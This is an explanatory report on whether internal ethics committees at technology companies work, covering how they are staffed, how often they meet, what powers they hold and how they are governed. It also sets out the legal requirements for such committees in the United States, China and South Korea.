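# Can internal ethics committees at technology companies be effective? Composition, non-expert members, meeting frequency and independence

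## What is an internal ethics committee, and why do technology companies set one up?

An internal ethics committee is a standing group, made up mostly of a company's own employees, that reviews products, research or policies for ethical problems. Facebook created one for its research in 2014. Microsoft, Google and IBM established committees for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017 and 2018. Much of what such a committee reviews is legal or not yet covered by law, so the members have to work out what the company ought to do. Supporters hope that employees who know a product well can catch harms before they affect the public. Critics doubt that employees will often stop what their employer wants to sell.

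In 2016 Facebook, now part of Meta, published its procedure for reviewing research in *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016). Suppose, as an invented example, that a data scientist there wanted to study how people use the site after a break-up. The scientist would first take the idea to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve a study of the colour of a button, but a break-up is a deeply personal topic, so the lead would pass this proposal to a group of five experts with experience in research, research ethics, law and policy. Sorting proposals by risk, so that only some go to the full committee, is called triage. The five would weigh the likely benefits against risks such as a loss of privacy or harm to vulnerable people, and they could ask specialists inside or outside the company for advice. Work could begin only when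 the full group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the drawbacks.

On paper, then, one unconvinced member could hold up a study. Jackman gave no figures for how often that happened and did not mention any way for scientists to appeal if their proposals were not approved.

Reviewers at other companies look at sales as well as studies. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency that asked for a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee entered the three uses in a central tool, which routed them to a "Responsible AI Champ", a local colleague whose job is to promote the company's AI policies. The Champ assessed them with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved. A permanent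 office thus does part of the work that Facebook gave to a panel. Such a review can end in a refusal. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

### Committees, councils and boards

People use the term "ethics board" for very different bodies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines one as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which is broad enough to cover nearly all of them.

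An internal ethics committee answers to management, which picks its members and can rewrite its rules. Researchers sometimes call it an algorithm review board when it examines algorithms or AI systems on technical as well as ethical grounds. An external advisory council consists of outsiders whom the company appoints, and it can advise but not decide. Google closed its council about a week after announcing it in 2019, and most members of a similar board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022. A committee of the board of directors, such as an audit committee, has far more authority because directors can replace senior executives, but its members owe a legal duty to the company. A company can also set up an external board as a separate legal entity and agree in advance to carry out its decisions. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, which rules on what content stays on Facebook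 and Instagram.

Schuett and colleagues see the main structural choice as whether the board sits inside or outside the company. Insiders find things out more easily because they know whom to ask and understand the company's habits well enough to notice when an account of a project leaves something out. But senior managers can dismiss members of an internal board or shut it down, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have little protection. They find it hard to oppose the people who set their pay, so they depend on good relations with management to get anything done.

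An external board is the opposite in most of these respects. Its members are less influenced by the company's internal incentives, a contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions, and the public has more reason to believe the company's commitment. One board could also serve several companies and gain experience across them. But outsiders know only what the company tells them and what they can find out themselves, and few companies will let a body they do not control overrule them. The contract also offers limited protection, because a court would normally make a company that broke it pay compensation rather than follow the board's decision.

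Schuett and colleagues reason from corporate structure and a few well-known cases; they did not measure what either type of board achieves. They argue that internal boards usually lack enforceable powers, but such boards can still have authority within a company. Facebook's five reviewers had go/no-go power, the authority to approve or stop a project, because company procedure gave it to them. That authority was not legally enforceable, and managers could have withdrawn it, but until they did, a scientist could not simply ignore the reviewers.

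### From research ethics to product review

Companies took the idea from medicine. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, that followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the press exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. It required institutions applying for federal health funding for research on people to establish an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines a study's risks to its subjects. Other countries call it a research ethics committee.

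An IRB generally reviews the research plan before the research starts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives it authority to approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and requires at least one member who has no other tie to the institution. About 2,300 of these boards operate in the United States, but it is less clear how well they protect people. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the two agencies that oversee the boards had not assessed how effective the boards' reviews were, partly because nobody had validated measures for doing so. Companies that copied the model therefore adopted a prestigious system whose effectiveness was unproven.

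The rules left out most of what companies do. Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, found it odd that a university researcher must justify an experiment on people to an IRB in advance, even when it is meant to benefit them, while a company using the same techniques and kinds of staff can experiment on thousands of customers without doing so, even when it aims to profit at their expense. Calo's examples of consumers losing out included banks that used software to reorder transactions to collect the most overdraft fees.

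As a thought experiment, Calo proposed a lighter form of review than IRBs for companies, since they have to work fast, guard trade secrets and satisfy investors. Government or industry would commission a statement of principles for consumer research, modelled on the Belmont Report, which set out the principles of American research ethics in the 1970s. Each company that studied consumers at scale would then form a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering, who would follow rules set in advance. The committee could quickly clear projects plainly meant to help consumers, but would look more closely at a study of, for example, how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund. Calo expected companies to find plenty of ways to game the system, but still thought that the habit of systematic review would do some good.

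Facebook supplied the test case a year later, in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook published an experiment on 689,003 users with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both done the work while at Cornell University. For one week in January 2012, they had altered the News Feed, the ranked stream of friends' posts. For some users, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time they viewed the feed. For others, the same applied to posts with negative words, and control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points.

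Those effects are tiny, and the uproar was mostly about consent. Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part; the researchers relied on the general data policy that everyone accepts on joining. Verma (2014) explained in the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* how the study was published without an IRB's approval. Cornell's board had decided that the work fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules, which is the gap Calo had described.

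That October, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer, conceded part of the criticism. He wrote in *Research at Facebook* that the study would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people", and announced a panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Two years later, Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, also of Facebook, described the resulting process in a law review article. According to a summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, the standing committee consisted of five employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy. Jackman's own post does not include communications in its list of skills. The inclusion of communications expertise on the panel suggests that Facebook wanted to consider how a study would look as well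 as whether it was ethical.

AI committees followed as politicians and the public paid more attention to the technology's failures. Microsoft set up its committee in 2017, and Google and IBM set up theirs in 2018, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called its committee the Institutional Review Committee, which is close to the medical name. According to Schuett and colleagues, it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

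A committee that reviews AI products has a broader job than an IRB, which protects the people whom researchers study. The committee has to consider people who may never have dealt with the company. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports that Google's cloud unit spent weeks discussing a project to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to, then declined it. The loan applicants had the most to lose, but they were the financial firm's customers rather than Google's.

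### Why companies want one, and what critics suspect

The best argument for a committee is that somebody inside the company will have to make these decisions anyway, because new products arrive before the laws that might govern them and published principles need interpreting in each case. Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, a guide for organisations, uses the example of the principle that a firm should be able to explain its automated decisions to the people they affect. The firm must still decide whether this calls for a written account or a list of the factors that counted, whether the customer must be able to discuss the decision with a person, and whether a loan needs a fuller explanation than a film recommendation. Without a committee, an engineer with a deadline will answer such questions. A committee can bring lawyers, ethicists and technical staff together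 to answer them, and it can keep a record of past cases so that the next team gets a consistent answer.

Companies also have self-interested reasons to set up a committee. Calo argued that review could prevent a newspaper scandal, make regulators' reactions easier to predict and lend some legitimacy to studying consumers for profit. The Northeastern University guide lists trust and risk management, and adds that ethical capacity lets organisations shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight". These motives are not bad in themselves. Fear of a scandal gives a company a real reason to let its committee stop projects, but only while that fear lasts.

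Critics see the same motives as evidence that the committees are for show. After Google closed its advisory council in April 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner described a trend of "ethics-washing" in Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), in which companies use ethics "as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". Ethics-washing means using the appearance of ethical oversight to gain credit or avert regulation without changing conduct. It doesn't require anyone to lie. The members may be sincere, and their sincerity makes the committee more convincing. But the company gets credit when it announces the committee, whatever the members later decide, and if their decisions stay secret, outsiders cannot tell a strict committee from an inactive one.

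Two findings fit that picture but do not prove the charge. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI and that none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. A committee could still do useful work that its company keeps private. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported cuts to ethics staff as the companies raced each other to release AI products. But ethics teams are not the same as review committees, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* still describes a central process of oversight before release in 2025–2026. However, a committee that survives such cuts may lose the people who prepared its cases.

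When a harm would embarrass the company, self-interest and ethics both favor avoiding it. They conflict when the harm is profitable and unlikely to become public. The banks Calo describes were earning money from overdraft fees, so a review committee there would have had to ask its employer to give up that revenue. The most persuasive answer to the charge of ethics washing would therefore be a refusal to do something that would have benefited the company, which outsiders could verify. Microsoft's refusal of the California police request plausibly meets the first condition, but the account of it comes from Microsoft, which leaves the second in doubt.

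When Facebook announced its panel in 2014, a commentator at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) declined to call it good or bad without knowing who sat on it and how it worked. The open questions included whether Facebook's lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics and whether a scientist could appeal. The commentator also pointed out that more review is not always better, since institutional review boards (IRBs) both approve studies they should have stopped and obstruct studies worth doing.

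Those doubts involve separate questions about a committee's membership, meetings, power and outside review. Who sits on a committee affects what it notices. Facebook's five members were employees and experts, with no seat for a lay member, someone a company picks for having no professional expertise in the matter, or for an affected user, someone who uses the product or bears its consequences. Such people might object to paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good, where a panel of specialists would not see it. How often the members meet, and how early in a project, affects whether they can still change anything. Committees also differ in power. The sample process in the Northeastern guide ends in a report on a project's ethical issues, which the team is free to disregard, whereas Facebook's group could keep a study from starting. Finally, a committee needs outside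 review, in which people who neither sit on it nor answer to the company's management examine its work or its conclusions. Without that, the public would have only the company's word that the committee works, even if it had excellent members, weekly meetings and a veto.

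## Who sits on these committees, and how often do they meet?

Most members are specialists or managers who already work for the company, and few committees appear to hold full meetings more than once a month. Companies publish little about their committees, so it is hard to be more definite. The best detail comes from researchers who interviewed staff on condition of anonymity. Company documents add some names and job titles, but very few numbers.

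### How common are committees?

Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues surveyed companies in 2019 about how they identified ethical risks (*Management Structures and Functions*, 2024). Of the respondents, 33% chose the answer that covered formal review by an internal committee, an advisory board or a specialised body such as an IRB. More than 40% had only an informal process or none.

The 2019 survey probably overstates how common internal ethics committees were at the time. The answer grouped them with advisory boards and IRBs, and Hirsch and colleagues thought companies that took data ethics seriously were overrepresented. But the researchers also expected committees to spread, and companies use far more AI now than they did then. The share today could be well above a third, though the survey is too old to show whether it is.

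Many companies gave the job to one person instead. Almost 90% of the companies surveyed had a chief privacy officer, and 17% had a chief data ethics officer, a new post at the time. Hirsch and colleagues also interviewed managers between 2017 and 2019. One said the privacy team had become "the de facto ethics team" because colleagues kept bringing it questions that went beyond privacy. In companies with both an ethics officer and a committee, the two might share the work of setting policy, and the committee usually decided the highest-stakes cases.

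Members of these committees generally came from legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics and engineering, and some companies added staff from government affairs or corporate social responsibility. Facebook's five reviewers fit this pattern. The business unit behind the project usually had a representative too, who would know the project well but might also want it to go ahead.

### Eight boards in detail

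*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) gives the fullest account of how such bodies work. The three researchers, from the nonprofit research institute RTI International, contacted 35 people who work with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. They preferred to interview technical staff rather than executives and marketing people, who might know a company's approach without having gone through it themselves.

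Eight of the 17 people had a review board at their organisation. Everyone who worked in health or finance had one, but only one of the three people at tech companies did. None of the organisations called theirs an "algorithm review board", though the researchers judged that all eight fitted the description.

| Sector | Members | How they join | What they review | Meetings | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
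| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, representatives of industry and nonprofits | Volunteer | Projects, according to risk | Quarterly | None |
| Tech | At least one person with a technical background and one with a sociotechnical background | Volunteer | Documentation | Ad hoc, before a release | None |
| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist, manager or director | Volunteer | Everything | Ad hoc, before a release | Majority vote |
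| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Volunteer | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader; others as needed, such as a health equity expert | Part of the job | Everything | Monthly, plus asynchronous work and ad hoc reviews before a release | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Clinicians | Volunteer | Whatever developers ask them to, during development | Asynchronous | None |
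| Finance | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Everything, according to risk | Asynchronous | Consensus |
| Finance | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Everything, according to risk | Asynchronous | Consensus |

A person with a sociotechnical background studies how a technology and the people around it affect each other. Members of an asynchronous board read the documents and respond on their own schedule, and a smaller group meets if it needs to.

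Five of the eight boards had go/no-go power: both in finance and three of the four in health. The tech board's members read the documentation before a release but could not stop it. Decision rules varied considerably among the five. If the health board that votes unanimously needs every vote to approve a tool, as seems likely, a single lawyer or clinician can hold it up, as one unconvinced reviewer could at Facebook. On the board where the co-chairs decide, the other members are in effect advisers.

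All three boards whose members served as part of their jobs could block a project, compared with two of the five that relied on volunteers. Eight boards are too few to show a causal link, and the sectors differ in other ways. Model risk officers already checked the statistical models that banks rely on, so banks could extend an existing system to AI. A panel of these officers may not count as an ethics committee, because their main concern is whether a model works as intended, and a model that does can still harm a borrower.

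How often a board meets is a poor guide to its power. The government board met every quarter but had no power to make decisions, while the finance boards had no regular full meetings but could stop any model in the company. Meeting frequency also doesn't show how long a review takes. One person in finance said that a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month. One interviewee in health said that the process took more than a year for tools that work with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Hadley and colleagues inferred that frequent meetings are not a sign of success, but they had no data on which boards succeeded.

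Some of the variation came from practical problems. Two organisations had more volunteers than they needed, while another struggled to get work on time from people whose main jobs came first. One board stopped requiring every developer to present a report in person because its members could not coordinate their schedules. Another organisation still required a presentation for every algorithm and opened the session to all its data scientists, so people outside the board could also raise objections. The two interviewees whose boards had 12 or more members said that groups of three or four did the reviews.

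Only the government board listed members from other organisations. None of the eight boards listed a patient, a borrower or any other affected user as a member, although health and finance boards approve tools that directly affect them.

The interviews also suggest why an organisation would set up a new body instead of using an IRB or appointing one responsible person. Nobody thought an IRB was enough to ensure responsible use of AI. Interviewees objected that IRBs cover only research, that data projects are often exempt from IRB review, and that IRBs are not designed to monitor a product for years after its release. Four interviewees worked at organisations where one person could approve algorithms, which made decisions quicker and responsibility clearer. But interviewees worried that this person would have too much work, too narrow a range of knowledge and perhaps a conflict of interest,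 and that the arrangement would fail when the person left.

### What helps a board and what gets in its way

Hadley and colleagues asked all 17 people what makes the internal governance of AI succeed. Ten mentioned fitting it into the organisation's existing governance, such as risk management, legal audit or privacy review. Six mentioned support from leaders, and three people thought this mattered most, because leaders who care provide staff, money and attention. Six mentioned developers receptive to the work, and six mentioned an existing culture of regulation.

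These answers cover responsible AI programmes in general, including policies and training as well as boards. They also come from technical staff, some of whom build the models that a board reviews. Developers find a board easier to work with when it fits smoothly into existing procedures, but it could fit smoothly partly because it seldom objects to anything. The answers are therefore better evidence of what keeps a board running than of what makes it useful to the public.

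Money was by far the most common obstacle. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described a tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said people saw governance as a cost because it slowed development, and three said their organisations put rapid deployment ahead of ethics. Three feared that governance structures would be vulnerable in a downturn. Two people in finance and healthcare disagreed and said their organisations would not compromise even when governance was expensive, partly because they valued a good reputation so highly. The same self-interest leads companies to set up committees, and it seems to be stronger where a mistake can harm patients' health or lose customers their savings.

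Six people said it was hard to hold anyone responsible, especially where the board could not decide whether a project went ahead. Seven mentioned the feeling that a board is just more bureaucracy. Four, who work inside such organisations themselves, worried that a company could use the board as marketing, a practice known as ethics washing.

The interviewees had more trouble saying how they would know whether their board was working. One health board counted its approvals and the problems it caught before deployment. Another counted the tools it had registered, the reviews it had done and their outcomes. One finance board tracked findings that were overdue for a fix, and the other pointed to the absence of public failures. Two boards had yet to choose a measure, and none of the interviewees could name a threshold for success.

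Most of these figures measure activity. A board that approves everything will still complete plenty of reviews, and a company can have no public failures because it was lucky or because nobody outside noticed its failures. The number of problems caught before deployment comes closest to what an outsider would want to know, but a low number could mean that developers are careful or that reviewers are careless. The lack of a good measure also affects staff. One interviewee said that people who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because their employers judge them by how much code they write or how efficient they are, and neither measure counts the harms they prevent.

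Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards appeared to be the most actively used and most impactful approach to governing AI inside organisations. The finding about impact rests on interviewees' impressions. The researchers did not compare what organisations released with and without a board, and they did not check interviewees' accounts against records. Nobody else can check them either, because the organisations are anonymous. The researchers also acknowledged that their sample was deliberately narrow and that technical staff at a large company may not see everything that happens before or after their own part of the work.

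Only one of the eight boards was in the tech sector, and it was among the weakest. One board is too few to show that tech boards are generally weak, and the powerful boards in health and finance can't be assumed to be typical of tech either. The interviews also date from 2023, when only three of the 17 interviewees talked about using generative AI, which is now a large part of what such boards have to review.

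### What four companies publish about their own committees

Microsoft describes its system in unusual detail. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council. Senior leaders hold quarterly oversight meetings with it.

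The Council can hardly review individual products at those meetings. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that help decide which patients get care first, and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The Council would have to review more than 110 sensitive uses at each quarterly meeting, even without the generative AI products. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, sensitive uses go to the Office of Responsible AI, the permanent team that also handled the police request for facial recognition. For generative AI products, employees answer a few factual questions, and an automatic system directs them to the requirements that apply. The overview now lists Microsoft's older committee, Aether, under research, with the role of keeping the company up to date on new issues.

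So executives set Microsoft's policy a few times a year, and full-time staff apply it every day. The executives have a clear meeting frequency, but the idea barely applies to the staff.

IBM has a similar structure, with a board in the middle. Representatives in each business unit, called AI Ethics Focal Points, review projects first. They consider what data a project uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could repurpose it to cause harm. They handle the cases they can and pass the rest to the board. A committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps set how much risk the company will accept, according to an IBM article on its governance.

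For the board's fifth anniversary, IBM (2024) published a review that quotes eight members by name, all of them IBM employees. (IBM dates the board to 2019, a year later than Reuters did.) They included the chief privacy officer, the company's leader on AI ethics, a research fellow, a policy specialist and the executives in charge of sustainability, social responsibility and workplace culture. The eighth, Ritika Gunnar, managed products for IBM's data and AI software, so the board might have to review at least one member's own products.

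IBM has since renamed this body the Responsible Technology Board. In 2024 its mission was to provide "governance and decision-making". IBM's current page gives the mission as "governance, standards and practical application of principles". The change may mean nothing, but IBM does not say in either version whether the board can stop a project. The co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to a car's brakes, which they say are there to let people drive faster.

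Google describes its committees' powers more clearly than their membership. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models, while separate forums and expert reviews deal with the applications Google builds on them. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors makes recommendations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Google's overview of these forums names no members and gives no meeting schedules.

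It is also unclear how Google's review bodies relate to one another. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a Responsibility and Safety Council that monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. Google's overview two months later does not list the Council among the forums, so readers cannot tell whether it advises the Launch Review forum, overlaps with it or does something else. The arrangements have probably changed again since. In August 2026, Google was moving a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

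OpenAI's best-documented body is an external advisory council. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six experts, with a short biography of each. They advise on how ChatGPT and the video app Sora affect people's mental health. OpenAI states that it remains responsible for its own decisions.

The table compares these bodies. "Not stated" means that the company does not give the detail in its description of the body, but may have published it elsewhere.

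| Body | Size | Outsiders | Disciplines | Lay members or users | Meetings | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Responsible AI Council | Not stated | None; members are company executives | Engineering, sales and business functions | None; Microsoft consults teenagers through a separate youth council | Quarterly oversight meetings | Guides policy; a permanent office reviews sensitive uses |
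| Google: DeepMind Launch Review forum | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Approves model releases |
| Google: AGI Futures Council | Not stated | Alphabet directors sit with senior managers; share not stated | Not stated | None mentioned | Not stated | Recommends |
| IBM: Responsible Technology Board | Not stated; IBM quoted eight members in 2024 | None among those eight | Privacy, research, policy, products, sustainability and others | None among those eight | Not stated | Reviews cases from business units; power to stop them not stated |
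| OpenAI: Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Six listed | All | Psychology, neuroscience, computing, paediatrics and public health | None listed | "Recurring"; number not stated | Advises |

OpenAI names every member of a council that has no decision-making power, while Google doesn't say who sits on the forum that approves its models. With so few bodies this could be a coincidence, but a company plausibly gains much more from naming a prominent adviser, such as a Harvard researcher, than from naming the managers who approve its launches. Schuett and colleagues point out that famous members add "glamor" to a board, which the company can use for public relations. The company may also want to shield the managers from lobbying.

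The same imbalance affects what researchers know about size. When Schuett and colleagues compared ethics boards in 2023, they listed 20 members for Microsoft's Aether, 22 for Meta's Oversight Board, eight for Google's short-lived council and 11 for Axon's first board. Axon's replacement for that board had 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. Of these, only Aether was an internal committee. The figures for meetings also come from external boards. Google's council had planned four meetings a year and Axon's first board held two, with informal contact in between. The full Oversight Board met annually, with extra meetings in emergencies. Figures on the usual size or schedule of corporate ethics boards therefore mostly describe groups of outsiders, who have other jobs and cannot drop in on a product team, so they reveal little about how an internal committee works.

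### What the gaps hide

To learn whether membership or meeting frequency makes any difference, a researcher would need to know who sits on a fair number of committees, how often each one meets and what each one decided. The researcher could then see whether committees with outside members turn down more projects, or whether committees that meet monthly catch problems that those meeting quarterly miss. The best study so far covers eight anonymous boards and doesn't include their decisions. Advice on the ideal size or schedule of an internal ethics committee is therefore informed guesswork.

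Microsoft's 450 sensitive uses in a year may have been reviewed carefully or approved with little scrutiny, depending on how many people reviewed them and for how long. A team of 50 could spend weeks on the hardest cases, while members of a team of five would each have to finish nearly two cases a week on top of any other work.

It also matters who takes part in each decision. A product manager on a board like IBM's might leave the room when their own product comes up, or might cast the deciding vote. A list of members would not show which happens, but without one an outsider cannot tell that there may be a conflict of interest.

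Hadley and colleagues observed that organisations have dismantled some of their publicised efforts, sometimes quietly. If a company never announced who sat on its committee or when it met, outsiders may not notice that it has stopped meeting.

Companies have some good reasons for discretion. Cases can involve trade secrets or a customer's plans, and employees may speak more freely if the public does not know who argued for what. Those reasons do not apply to the number of members, the share who come from outside or the number of meetings in a year. IBM reports in *Responsible business governance* that a different internal group, which steers its work on responsible business, meets every quarter. It could presumably also publish how often its technology board meets without revealing secrets.

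## What do laws require of ethics committees?

China requires companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee, and it sets the committee's minimum size, mix of members, voting rule and deadlines. South Korea lets companies decide whether to have one. The United States has detailed rules for institutional review boards (IRBs), but those rules do not cover most of what technology companies do. None of the three has a general rule that gives affected users a seat on the committee.

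### China's rules of 2023

China's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), translated in AGORA, a database of AI laws, took effect on 1 December 2023. The measures apply to universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies. An organisation that works in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The measures do not define a sensitive area, so a company has some room to argue that it is exempt.

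A committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts in the field, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from other organisations. In ethnic minority areas, some members must also know local conditions. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. Every member must be competent in ethics review, which makes it hard to give a seat to an ordinary user.

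Suppose a company wants to build software that infers people's moods from their messages. The project's leader first assesses the risks, using a method the committee has drawn up. If the measures cover the project, the leader applies for review. The application includes the research plan, the risks and how the team would control them, an emergency plan, the source of the data and a declaration of conflicts of interest.

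At least five members, representing the different membership categories, must attend the meeting. They can invite experts to advise but not to vote. The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask the team to revise and resubmit it, or refuse it with reasons. Any of these decisions needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, a less strict rule than Facebook's requirement of full agreement. At a meeting of five, that means four votes, so two members can block approval but cannot refuse the project by themselves.

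The committee generally has 30 days to decide after it accepts an application. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee. After approving a project, the committee must usually check on it at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks have changed.

Two members can approve a project without a meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, but the project goes to the full committee if either member objects or has doubts. In an emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

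### A second review for high-risk work

Some projects need approval twice. The 2023 measures list seven kinds of work that must go to "expert reconsideration", a second review that a government department organises. Four of them are in biology and medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos. The other three involve computing:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
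- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The company's own committee reviews the project first. If the committee approves it, the company applies to the provincial authority or the ministry responsible for its industry, which assembles a panel of at least five experts. The panel must include respected specialists in the field and experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the company's committee cannot serve on the panel, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the project.

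The panel examines whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. It can question the committee and the scientists, and two-thirds of all its experts must agree on a verdict. The department normally replies within 30 days, and the committee must then base its final decision on the panel's opinion. If the project goes ahead, the committee must check on it at least every six months, twice as often as for ordinary work.

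The panel reviews only projects that the committee has approved, so it can correct a committee that was too lenient but not one that wrongly refused a project. That makes sense if the main worry is that employees will approve what their employer wants. The panel is independent of the company but not of the government, and the measures require it to consider China's technological development as well as the risks.

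### What the 2026 measures for AI add

Ten Chinese government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted separate trial measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). The measures were issued on 3 April and took effect immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full translation, describes them as requiring all companies that develop AI to set up an ethics committee. The measures themselves appear to be narrower, because they require companies to set up committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which limits the duty to sensitive research.

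An AI committee must meet the membership conditions in the 2023 measures and also include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A small change in the quorum rule may matter more. Under the 2023 measures, a meeting must include the different categories of member, including people from other organisations. The AI measures also require five members from different categories, but they refer to the new list of professional fields. A company must still appoint an outsider, but it is less clear that the outsider has to attend when the committee decides.

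The new measures are more specific about what the committee should examine. It must consider whether the project has social value, whether the team chose its training data sensibly and took steps against discrimination, whether users can intervene in the system's basic operation, and whether the team keeps logs that would let somebody trace a failure. An applicant who disagrees with a decision now has three working days to appeal, and the committee must reconsider within seven working days if the grounds are good.

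Small companies may not have seven suitable people. The 2023 measures already required organisations without an adequate committee to commission another committee. The AI measures create a more formal option, a "service centre" that can review projects for other organisations and must have full-time qualified staff. Local authorities and ministries supervise these centres and can ask them to carry out expert re-examination, the new name for the second review. A centre may not both review and re-examine the same activity.

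That ban does not prevent another conflict of interest. Service centres can also sell training and advice, and nothing in the measures stops a centre from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it. A centre that depends on such commissions would have a reason to please its clients, much as employees have a reason to please their employer.

The AI measures' own list of work that needs re-examination repeats the three computing items from 2023 almost word for word. But a broad exemption may let a project skip re-examination if it already falls under the rules for registering or approving recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI services, and those rules include ethical requirements. Many of the chatbots and feeds that the public uses could qualify, and the company's own committee might then be the only body that conducts a full ethics review of them.

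### South Korea's optional committee

Private-sector AI ethics committees are optional under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 28 is titled "Establishment of private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees" in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official translation (2026), which includes the amendments Parliament made shortly before the Act came into force. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an introduction to the law from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the Act as encouraging such committees. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that Korean law does not generally require a company to have a dedicated AI committee.

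According to FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* (2025), a company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $21,000) if it fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI, appoint a Korean representative when required, or obey a corrective order. The paper lists no fine for lacking an ethics committee.

*헬스케어 생성형 인공지능 연구에 대한 기관생명윤리위원회의 역할과 생명윤리법 개정 방향* (Kim, 2025), a paper on research ethics boards and healthcare AI, lists three main jobs for a committee if a company sets one up: checking that the organisation follows ethical principles, investigating safety problems and human rights violations, and supervising AI work and its results. This is formally a wider role than an IRB's.

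South Korea's national AI ethics principles, the *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, are also voluntary and have no legal force. The government published them on 21 August 2026. They set out three values, such as human dignity, and seven principles, such as fairness and safety. The document gives no order of priority for when two principles conflict, and calls for the people involved to find a balance together. A Korean committee would therefore have to make many of the hard choices itself.

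The Act does impose duties on companies whose AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for example in healthcare or lending. As FPF explains, these companies must manage risks, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records of what they did. South Korea regulates some of the tasks an ethics committee might perform but lets the company choose who performs them. That suits a firm that already has a capable risk department, but it also allows all the decisions to be made by managers of the product in question.

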